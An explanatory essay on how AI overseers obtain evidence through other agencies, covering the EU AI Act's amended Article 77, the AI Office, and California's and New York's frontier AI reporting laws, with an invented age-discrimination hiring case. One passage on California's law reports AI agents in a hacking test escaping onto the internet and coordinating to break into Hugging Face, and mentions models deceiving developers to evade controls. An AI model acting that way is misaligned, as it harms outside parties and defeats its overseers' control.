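# When AI Overseers Must Get Their Evidence Through Another Agency

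## What does it mean for an overseer to have no direct access to evidence?

Governments often divide the oversight of AI systems among several public bodies. A product regulator may check whether a system meets technical rules while an equality body enforces discrimination law against the employer that uses it, and the two can have different legal powers to demand records. An overseer has direct access to evidence when it can order the firm or agency that holds a record to hand it over. It has mediated access when it must get the record through another authority. In that case, the overseer is the requesting body and the other authority is the gatekeeper. What the requesting body can learn about a harmful system depends on what the gatekeeper passes along and how soon.

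In an invented case set in 2028, an equality body receives nine complaints about a retail chain. Every complainant is over fifty and was rejected for a shop job within minutes of applying. The chain screens applications with software from an outside firm. The equality body suspects that the software marks older people down, but it cannot demand records from either company, because only the national regulator for AI products has that power.

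Suppose the chain's records, which nobody has examined, show 2,000 applicants, 500 of them fifty or older. The software put 200 people forward for interview: 180 of the 1,500 younger applicants (12%) and 20 of the 500 older ones (4%). At equal rates, 50 older applicants would have been put forward, 30 more than were. The software would still have turned down 450 older people. It actually turned down 480, and none of them can tell from a rejection email whether they are one of the extra 30. Nine complaints are about what one might expect from either a biased system or a fair one with some disappointed applicants. The two percentages would be much better evidence of whether the software is biased, but the equality body cannot calculate them.

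### Who holds what

The EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, has terms for most of the parties. Under the definitions in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the software firm is the provider because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The AI product regulator, the gatekeeper in this example, is the market surveillance authority, which checks whether systems comply with the Act. The equality body, which is the requesting body, is a rights authority, meaning a public body that enforces fundamental-rights law. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act so that rights authorities ask the market surveillance authority for documents made under the Act. The amendment does not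 affect any power an equality body has under national law to question employers, but the example assumes that this equality body has no such power.

The gatekeeper itself has wide powers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and to the data sets they used to train and test a high-risk system. Source code is subject to an access threshold, a condition the authority must meet before it can see the code. The authority must show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and that it has exhausted testing and documents or found them insufficient.

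In the retail case, the nine complaints went to the equality body, which has a reason to examine the system but no power to do so. The market surveillance authority has that power, but until somebody forwards the complaints, it has no particular reason to examine this system over the others it supervises. The applicants know least of all. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, which gives a rejected applicant a reason to wonder about the software but doesn't give them anyone else's result to compare with their own.

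### Five kinds of evidence

Technical documentation is the file that a provider must write about its own system. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the required contents, and several are relevant to the complaints: what the software optimises for, where its training data came from, how accurate it is for specific groups of people, how the provider measured potentially discriminatory effects, and what the provider has changed since release. If the software firm trained its system on the chain's past hires, who were mostly in their twenties, the file should contain some indication of that.

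This can happen even if the software doesn't use age as an input. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide written for Europe's equality bodies, describes a CV-screening system that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance and so marks down people who took parental leave. Graduation year could act as a proxy for age in the same way. The trouble with the file is that the company under suspicion wrote it. Mittelstadt points out that providers define a system's intended purpose and expected accuracy, so a provider can set a low expectation for one group and then describe a large gap as normal operation. A more ordinary possibility is that the software firm tested for differences between men and women but not between age groups, and wrote a thorough file with nothing in it about the complaint.

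Logs are the records a system makes automatically as it runs. In the hiring case, a log might hold one line per application, with the time, the software version and the score. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 12*, the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If an applicant complains four months after a rejection and the two authorities then spend three months corresponding, the company may already have lawfully deleted the relevant lines.

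Outcome data record who applied, how old they were, who got an interview and who got the job. The 4% and 12% figures come from these data. The Act has no record by that name. The closest equivalent is the data that *Article 72* requires providers to collect on how a system performs after release, some of which comes from deployers. Mittelstadt cautiously suggests that the rules oblige deployers to send back statistics that would allow a comparison between groups. The chain would keep its ordinary personnel files with or without the AI Act, so a right to documents made under the Act may well not cover them. The scores may also be only in the logs and the ages only in the personnel files, in which case someone has to join the two before either is much use.

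Incident reports are the only evidence on this list that should reach the equality body without its having to ask. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, damage to property and breaches of EU fundamental-rights law, and the market surveillance authority must inform the rights authorities when a report concerns such a breach. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system. That is plausible for a death or a power failure, which people notice, but less so for the hiring software. The software firm's staff see only scores, one applicant at a time, so they have nothing to report until someone compares the two age groups.

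Some test results come from the provider, whose dated and signed test reports belong in the technical documentation. An authority might also want a new test to answer a question the provider did not examine. For the hiring software, a tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the dates that reveal the applicant's age, and compare the scores. The equality body cannot order this test itself, but it may send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for testing if the documents are not enough to establish whether a breach occurred. This power comes from a paragraph in the European Commission's text of *Article 77* that the 2026 amendment left in place. The market surveillance authority then organises the test, with the equality body closely involved. How inadequate the documents must be is open to argument. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative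 Note* (2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) proposed treating them as insufficient whenever facts needed to assess a breach, such as error rates by protected characteristic, are missing or unclear.

Some of this evidence may not exist. The duties to write technical documentation and keep logs apply to recruitment systems only from 2 December 2027. A private employer's system that was already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the retail chain bought its software in 2026 and the provider has changed little since, the gatekeeper might have nothing to send, even if it is willing.

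### Detection, proof and remedy

Detection means that an authority recognises that a system is causing harm. In the hiring case, it happens when an official sees 4% next to 12% and concludes that something is wrong with the software. Proof is separate and usually slower. A tribunal would ask whether the older applicants were as well qualified as the younger ones, whether the employer has a lawful justification, and whether the gap came from the software or from a recruiter who acted on its scores. Remedy means that something changes for the people affected: the provider corrects the software, the chain stops using it, or the rejected applicants receive compensation. Under the AI Act, as Mittelstadt explains, the market surveillance authority has the power to order a correction or withdrawal, so the equality body depends on that authority for remedy as well as detection.

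Any of these can happen without the others. One complainant might win her own case because of a careless email from a manager, without anyone learning about the other 29. Or the software firm might retrain its system for commercial reasons and happen to close the gap, ending the harm without any authority knowing about it. They also require different evidence. A rough table of interview rates by age might be enough for detection but nowhere near enough for proof.

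Of the three, detection is the hardest to measure. Proof produces judgments, and remedies produce orders and payments, which a researcher can count. Detection leaves a record only when it succeeds. Suppose an authority finds $D$ discriminatory hiring systems in a year and misses $U$ others. Its detection rate is

$$\frac{D}{D+U}$$

and nobody knows $U$. If the authority found ten systems and missed two, it caught 83% of them. If it found ten and missed ninety, it caught 10%. Its annual report would be the same in both cases. Trends don't rescue the figure, because a fall from ten discoveries to five could mean that employers have improved or that officials are seeing less. Average delays mislead in a similar way: the average time from the start of a harm to its discovery leaves out every harm that is still undiscovered, and those are likely to include the slowest cases.

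Mediated access also makes closed complaints harder to interpret. Suppose the equality body asks for the documentation, receives a file with no figures on age, and closes the complaint for lack of evidence. From the outside, that complaint looks the same as one about software that treated everybody fairly. This is a large part of why it is difficult to tell from an agency's own statistics how gatekeeping affects detection. An authority could estimate $U$ by testing hiring systems picked at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, but it would need access to those systems.

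### Five forms of gatekeeping

The equality body in the example faces a **sole gateway**, meaning that one authority controls the only legal route to the evidence. If that authority is slow or sends only half of what was requested, the equality body can press it or perhaps go to court, but it cannot request the evidence from the retail chain instead. IHREC called such an authority a "gatekeeper" when it objected to the amendment of Article 77.

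**Backup access behind a threshold** lets the second authority examine the firm directly, but only once it has met a set condition. For instance, the equality body might be allowed to inspect the chain's records after showing that the gatekeeper's material was inadequate. But to show this, it may have to explain what is missing from records it has never seen.

In other systems, a **first-tier body** must finish its work before a second body may act. For example, a labour inspectorate might have to close its own inquiry into the chain before the equality body could open one. Even if the equality body then had strong powers, the six-month period for keeping logs may have ended.

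A **lead authority** runs a case on behalf of authorities in several countries. In EU data protection law, this is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. If the software firm's main establishment were abroad, the authority in the applicants' country could raise concerns and comment, but the lead authority would direct the investigation and gather most of the evidence.

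A **secrecy rule** stops an agency from passing on information it already holds, or from letting others use it for a new purpose. The tax office may know the age of everyone the retail chain hired last year and be willing to help the equality body, but still have no right to share that information.

These forms can combine. Suppose the software firm also develops the general-purpose AI model on which its hiring tool runs. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a European Commission body, then has exclusive competence over the firm as provider, though not over the retail chain. A national market surveillance authority that suspects the firm of an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The equality body may therefore have to persuade the national authority, which must then persuade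 the AI Office, before anyone questions the provider. The AI Office can use what it collects in such an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, and a case under age-discrimination law may not count as such a purpose.

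## Whom must rights authorities ask under the EU AI Act?

Under an amendment to Article 77, rights authorities must ask the market surveillance authority for documents. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The original version was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the amendment replaced it six days before any authority could have used it.

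### Three versions of Article 77

The 2024 text let rights authorities request and see documentation about the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, policing and asylum. It did not specify whom they had to ask. A rights authority could plausibly have written directly to a software company, provided it informed the market surveillance authority of the request.

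In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) routed rights authorities' requests for evidence through the market surveillance authority. The Parliament and Council accepted this change and added some protections for rights authorities.

| | 2024 text | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
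| Whom to ask | Nobody named, but the market surveillance authority must get notice | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority |
| What to ask for | Documentation | Information or documentation | Information or documentation |
| Which systems | High-risk systems in Annex III | No Annex III limit | No Annex III limit |
| Format | Accessible | Accessible | Accessible language, machine-readable, electronic |
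| Speed | No rule | No rule | "Without undue delay" |
| Clause in Article 77 protecting powers under other laws | None | None | Yes |

Under all three versions, the rights authority must need the material to carry out its mandate.

Marked-up copies of the Act, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still show the deleted words in the middle of the new sentence, which makes it easy to get the Annex III limit wrong. The Official Journal text from the European Parliament and Council does not contain them. Their removal helps rights authorities. A provider whose software does a job on the Annex III list may decide that it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task, but must document that assessment. Under the 2024 wording, a rights authority had a weak claim to see the assessment, because the provider's position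 was that the system was not high-risk. The new wording removes that obstacle. This could matter quite a lot because, as EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, points out, the same amendment means the public database entry no longer includes the provider's reasons for exempting itself.

Article 77 is clumsily drafted in places. Paragraph 1a obliges the market surveillance authority to request material from the provider or deployer where necessary, so access is not limited to the authority's own papers, although the phrase "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority" in Article 77(1) could be read that way. The sentence in paragraph 1a ends with "without undue delay", which could apply to the whole process of granting access or only to sending the request to the company. Under Recital 36, which is clearer, the authority should respond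 to requests without undue delay. Neither the recital nor the article specifies a number of days.

None of the versions requires a rights authority to submit a "reasoned request" for documents. That phrase comes from the separate paragraph on testing. The question of reasons arose because of a draft interpretative note on Article 77. A subgroup of the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, was due to discuss the note on 9 December 2025. IHREC argued that the note should not introduce a duty to give reasons by interpretation. It accepted that a request needs some minimum explanation, but wanted the note to rule out refusing a request for inadequate reasoning once a body had met that minimum.

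In the hiring case, much would depend on the minimum the equality body must show to support its request. It can easily write that it enforces age-discrimination law and has received nine complaints about one employer. But if the market surveillance authority wanted evidence that the software treats older people worse, the equality body would need the interview rates by age, the very data it is trying to get.

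### The argument over the gatekeeper

The Commission presented the change as a way to strengthen cooperation. In its recital on Article 77, it wrote that the scope of cooperation and the list of bodies that benefit needed clarifying, and that requests should therefore go to the market surveillance authority. It described the amendments as technical, saw no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment, and expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. The Commission did not explain in the recital why cooperation required rights authorities to send requests through the market surveillance authority when they already had to notify it of each one.

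IHREC thought the change was more than technical. In a letter to the Irish government, it predicted delays, a heavy burden on market surveillance authorities, and filtering of information before it reached the bodies that had requested it. It wanted rights authorities to keep the power to ask companies directly. The same letter supported some central coordination, proposing a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, partly because Ireland has several rights authorities that might otherwise send the same company duplicate requests.

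How much rights authorities lost depends on what the 2024 text meant, and IHREC read it fairly cautiously. It asked for the interpretative note to confirm that Article 77 gave an autonomous right to documents, which a body could exercise by contacting companies where this was consistent with its national powers. If that condition limited the right, the 2024 text gave little direct access to a body without such powers, like the equality body in the hiring case. If it only cautioned bodies against exceeding their mandates, the equality body could have requested documents directly from the software firm, and the amendment removed that option. Nobody had tested either reading before the text changed.

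Europe's data protection authorities were milder. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported a central point of contact because it would be more efficient, but they wanted the law to clarify that market surveillance authorities are administrative points of contact, which carry out requests and transmit them to companies. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in its summary of the opinion, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), wrote that the role should be "strictly" that. The two bodies also asked that the independence and powers of data protection authorities remain unaffected, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*.

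The final text doesn't settle who decides whether a rights authority needs the document it requests. If the market surveillance authority decides, it is a gatekeeper rather than an administrative contact point that forwards requests. The text lacks the phrase the data protection authorities asked for, and it makes the duty to grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", one of which is necessity. But the market surveillance authority "shall" grant access, and Article 77 now protects the independence of rights authorities. The better reading is probably that the rights authority decides what its own mandate requires. Even then, a cautious official at the market surveillance authority could keep asking for further explanation, and the only time limit is the vague rule against undue delay.

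The critics got more of what they wanted on existing powers. After the joint opinion, a draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) added a passage to the preamble under which rights authorities keep any power they have to request information directly from companies. The final version of recital 36 keeps this passage, and Article 77(1) now has a shorter clause protecting the authorities' competences, tasks, powers and independence. A data protection authority that can already order a company to explain how it uses personal data can still do so without going through another agency.

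The clause protects existing powers but creates no new ones, so its value varies with national law, and it helps least the bodies that most needed Article 77. In June 2026, EDRi and its partners accepted that the clause was better than a reading that blocked existing powers, but called the outcome disappointing because the Act itself no longer contained a strong right of direct access. They expected friction and delay, especially for bodies that monitor police and migration systems. Like IHREC's warnings, this was a forecast, as no rights authority had yet made a request under either version.

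### One request, step by step

In the retail chain example, the recruitment software put forward 12% of younger applicants and 4% of older ones. It is now 2028, the provider released the software after the high-risk duties began, and the national market surveillance authority is responsible for it. The equality body asks that authority in writing for the technical documentation, the logs for the weeks in which the nine complainants applied, and any performance data the provider has collected since release. It can specify electronic files in a machine-readable format, so that its staff can load the logs into a spreadsheet. The Act also entitles it to material in accessible language, and it may need both. IHREC had argued that rights authorities should be able to choose between raw material and an explained version, because raw technical files are of little use to a discrimination lawyer and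 an explained version may leave things out.

The market surveillance authority may well have nothing in its own files, because providers keep their technical documentation and an authority that has never examined this product has had no reason to ask for it. Under paragraph 1a, the authority must then request the material from the provider or the deployer. In this case it would probably have to write to both, since the software firm has the technical file and the retail chain may control the logs.

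The software firm could object under Article 78(2), which, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary to assess the risk of AI systems and to exercise their powers under the Act. The firm could argue that the market surveillance authority is not assessing anything and wants the logs for a body that enforces a different law. The likely answer is that collecting material for rights authorities is now one of the authority's tasks under the Act, so whatever that task requires is necessary. A firm with good lawyers could still delay the request by some weeks with this argument.

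The same paragraph also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need them for the purpose they were obtained for. If the market surveillance authority had examined the software in 2027, found the paperwork in order and deleted the data sets, it would have no copy to share when the equality body asked in 2028, though the company might still have one.

When the documents arrive, the equality body takes on the confidentiality duties in Article 78. It must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as the conduct of investigations and legal proceedings. These duties govern how the material is handled and don't obviously entitle the market surveillance authority to withhold it. Article 78(4) does not affect authorities' obligations to exchange information. The equality body could not publish the software firm's file or simply email it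 to the nine complainants. It is less clear how much of the file could go before a tribunal. IHREC suggested that rights authorities might seek directions from a court when confidentiality conflicts with a right to information.

If the file contains no results by age, the equality body can make a reasoned request for testing under Article 77(3), and the market surveillance authority must organise the test "within a reasonable time". Under the draft interpretative note, as IHREC describes it, what counts as reasonable depends on the urgency and complexity of the case and on the authority's capacity, so an understaffed authority may lawfully take longer.

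The equality body also has a right to be closely involved in the test. The draft note interpreted this as consulting the body on the test plan, naming a contact person during testing, and sharing the detailed outputs and conclusions with it. IHREC wanted involvement at every stage so that the method would address the right at issue. A product regulator working alone might run an otherwise competent test without varying the applicants' age.

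The right to testing is also narrower than the right to documents. Article 77(1), which covers documents, no longer refers to high-risk systems, but Article 77(3), which covers testing, still does. If a provider has classified its software as not high-risk, the equality body could ask for the written assessment but would have no clear right to a test. It would first have to persuade the market surveillance authority to challenge the classification under Article 80.

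### Alerts that should arrive without a request

Incident reports have the most definite timing of any information that should reach rights authorities without their asking. A provider has at most 15 days to report. Its report is due as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the rules. The market surveillance authority must then alert rights authorities under Article 73(7), and IHREC proposed that it do so the same day or the next working day.

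Under Article 79(2), a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must also inform the relevant rights authorities and cooperate fully with them. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days.

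This provision requires companies to cooperate "as necessary" with both the market surveillance authority and the rights authorities. The equality body could therefore question the software firm directly and cite this duty, but only once the market surveillance authority has opened an evaluation. The duty is weaker than a power to order the production of records, though it is the closest thing to direct access that remains in these provisions.

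Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The hiring software could be one if its provider met every documentation and testing duty and the software still disadvantaged older applicants. IHREC reads the provision as requiring the market surveillance authority to consult rights authorities before ordering measures against such a system.

All of these duties depend on the market surveillance authority already knowing or suspecting something, and in the hiring case it still knows nothing. IHREC proposed early referral, in which market surveillance authorities would pass on signs of a possible rights problem before deciding to open an evaluation. This would help when an authority has a vague suspicion, but not when it has seen no sign of the harm. In that case, the equality body has to inform the authority. The new paragraph 1b obliges the two sides to exchange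 information where necessary, so the equality body could send its nine complaints and ask for both the documents and an evaluation under Article 79.

### Police and migration systems

Access is most restricted where a wrong decision can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 78(3) covers biometric, law enforcement and migration systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If national authorities have exchanged information about such a system in confidence, with each other or with the Commission, and disclosing it would jeopardise public and national security interests, nobody may disclose it without first consulting the authority it came from and the deployer. For a facial recognition system, the deployer is the police force whose conduct may be in question. The rule does not require the police to consent, so they have no formal veto, but they do get advance notice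 and a chance to argue that disclosure would be dangerous. The exchange does not cover sensitive operational data.

The rules are tighter still when the police or the immigration service is the system's provider because it developed the system itself. The technical documentation must stay on the agency's premises. The market surveillance authority can consult it or obtain a copy immediately on request, but only through staff with the right security clearance. Nothing in the provision gives an equality body's staff the same access. They would depend on what a cleared official at another agency could tell them, and that official may not know which details matter in a discrimination case.

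Rights authorities may struggle even to find out that a system exists. IHREC notes that they have no direct access to the restricted sections of the EU database of AI systems, and suggested that market surveillance authorities should supply redacted entries or sufficiently detailed summaries. A body cannot request the file on a system it does not know exists, so EDRi's worry about law enforcement and migration looks well founded. These restrictions were already in the Act, but the amendment added a compulsory intermediary for requests that were already subject to them.

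### When the AI Office is responsible

The national authority has limited powers over some systems because the AI Office is exclusively competent for them. Under the amended Article 75(1), this applies where a system runs on a general-purpose AI model and the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. The AI Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that are, or are part of, the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

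The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, along with systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment systems are not among the exceptions. The AI Office's exclusive competence covers the provider, but it covers a deployer only if the deployer is the same company or part of the same group. If the firm behind the hiring software had trained its own model, the national authority could therefore still obtain evidence from the retail chain, but the technical file would be with a firm that the AI Office supervises.

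If the software firm had licensed its model from another company, the national authority would keep the case but might lack information about the model. Under Article 75(3), an authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get the information but still can't finish investigating a high-risk system can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the AI Act. Details that matter only under age-discrimination law might not qualify. This is the firmest deadline for evidence in the arrangement, but only market surveillance authorities can use it.

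If the firm trained its own model, the national authority has to ask the AI Office to take up the case. Under Article 75(2a), the authority must send the request through the country's single point of contact and include the company's name, the facts, the provisions allegedly infringed, and "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting an infringement. This threshold is much higher than the one Article 77 sets for access to documents, and a suspicion based on nine rejected applicants might not meet it.

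The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and give reasons if it declines to act. It has four months to reply on whether it will investigate, and the reply does not include any documents. Waiting for it could use up most of the minimum period for keeping logs. The AI Office can order a company to preserve its records, which would solve the problem if it issued the order early enough.

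DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that, during the negotiations, the European data protection authorities asked what would happen if the AI Office were slow or unwilling to act. The duty to reply within four months and give reasons for inaction partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't let a national authority take over a case that the AI Office declines. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, was more favourable. It expected a stronger AI Office to improve information sharing and make enforcement more efficient, given clear safeguards and enough resources, but warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another".

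The Act's wording suggests that the equality body cannot skip the national authority and send an Article 77 request to the AI Office. Article 77 requests go to the "relevant market surveillance authority", and the Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national authority, which the AI Office is not. For AI systems that EU institutions use, Article 3 provides that references to market surveillance authorities mean the European Data Protection Supervisor, but the Act has no equivalent provision for the AI Office. Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, but sharing documents is a duty rather than a power.

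There is, however, a decent argument that the AI Office must answer rights authorities. Recital 33 gives the Office the role of a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises and refers to its having all of the "powers and responsibilities" of one, which include answering rights authorities. It would also be odd if the equality body could get the file on a small firm's recruitment tool but not on one from a company that trains its own large models. But a recital can only help to interpret an unclear article and can't replace its wording, so the question is open. A rights authority that needed an answer quickly would be unwise to rely on this route.

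Article 75a(8) adds another obstacle because it lets the AI Office use the information it collects only for the purpose of the AI Act. A rights authority could argue that sharing the documents serves that purpose, since Article 77 is part of the Act and protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims. A company could accept that argument and still object to the use of the documents in a discrimination case. The equality body's most dependable option may be an ordinary complaint. The European Parliament and Council allow the AI Office to use its powers after a complaint under Article 85, even before it opens an investigation. A complaint could therefore lead someone to examine the software, but it would not give the equality body the documents.

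Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's competence report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. For other high-risk systems, the report goes to the country where the incident occurred. If a Dublin firm supplied hiring software under the AI Office's competence and the applicants lived in Lisbon, the Irish authority could be the first national authority to hear about an incident. The ordinary rules on incidents still apply with the necessary changes, so the AI Office presumably has to alert rights authorities as well, but the text doesn't specify in which country.

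### A route with almost no track record

Article 77(2) gave member states until 2 November 2024 to identify their rights authorities, publish the list, and notify it to the Commission and the other member states. Ireland named nine bodies, including IHREC. Under the new route, every request also needs a working market surveillance authority to receive it. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission reported delays in designating the national authorities that enforce the Act, and the 2026 amendment cites the same delays among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. In a country that has published its list but has no working market surveillance authority, an equality body has nowhere to send its request, whereas under the 2024 text it could have tried asking the company.

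Most of the documents are still to come. Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but the duties to keep technical files and logs start only in December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems related to products under Annex I. EDRi adds that the exemption for systems already on the market gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

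## Who can demand evidence about AI systems in the United States and Britain?

California and New York both have laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents to one state agency and leave most of the enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. In each state the agency may pass what it receives to the attorney general, but it doesn't have to. Both laws are about frontier models and catastrophes. California's covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither law would help an official investigating a retail chain's hiring software, who would need older and more general powers.

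### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now law, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force, so the Office may not be the first to hear about the worst cases.

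The report need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use of a model, and describe what happened in "a short and plain statement". The Office reviews the report but has no power under the Act to demand the logs or test results behind it. Developers with revenue above $500 million also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

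The definition of an incident leaves out much that an overseer might want to know. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, got onto the internet and coordinated to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so this would not have counted as loss of control. It might have qualified under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that heading requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour, so a company's lawyers could argue either way about whether it applied.

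The Office may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When it does, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It isn't required to tell the Attorney General about an incident. The clause on sharing reports doesn't mention the summaries about internal use. Another clause restricts those summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and it is unclear whether the Attorney General's staff could qualify.

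Yet only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Failing to report an incident is a violation, but it is hard to detect because it leaves nothing in the Office's files. The Attorney General would have to hear about the incident from someone else and then check whether the Office received a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to developers above the $500 million line.

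Employees are the people most likely to bring evidence to the Attorney General. The Act protects those who report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The public sees very little of this because incident reports, risk summaries and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

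### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is also law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

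New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California.

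DIGIT may send incident reports and the summaries about internal use to other government bodies. It "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate". This is a little stronger than California's rule, because an official who never considered doing so would be in breach. The official may still decide against it, and the section sets no deadline for deciding. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, even after DIGIT has passed them to another agency.

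The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026). DIGIT has its own smaller penalty of $1,000 a day for developers who fail to register or register with false information. To register, each large developer must name a contact person "responsible for receiving inquiries" from DIGIT or other government bodies, under the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). This gives the attorney general's staff someone to write to, though the section doesn't set out what the company must answer. DIGIT could get more information by making rules, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that it may consider requiring further reports, including information from after an incident.

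Both offices are new. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will investigate potential harms as well as enforce the law. It does not have to wait for DIGIT. In September the attorney general invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

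In both California and New York, the agency that receives reports may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers may then comply with that rule instead. New York still requires a developer to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its Office of Emergency Services could have to ask a federal agency for reports about companies based in California.

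Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would be voluntary and need no new legislation.

### What attorneys general can demand for themselves

State attorneys general also have investigative powers much older than any AI law. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code give the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, similar powers over matters within their jurisdiction. Texas uses civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and don't require a lawsuit. Its attorney general sent them to Meta and Character.AI in August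 2025 while investigating chatbots that the companies allegedly marketed as mental health tools.

The threshold for demanding evidence is low. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's subpoenas, reasoning that an investigator may act on mere suspicion, or just to be assured that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must still be within the investigator's authority, reasonably definite and relevant. A national authority in the EU must show far more when it asks the AI Office to investigate.

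If the retail chain were in New York, persistent age discrimination would count as persistent illegality, and nine complaints would probably be enough for the attorney general to subpoena the chain's applicant records. The attorney general could then calculate the 4% and 12% interview rates without asking another agency. The chain could challenge the subpoena in court, which might take months, but it would have a legal duty to keep the records in the meantime.

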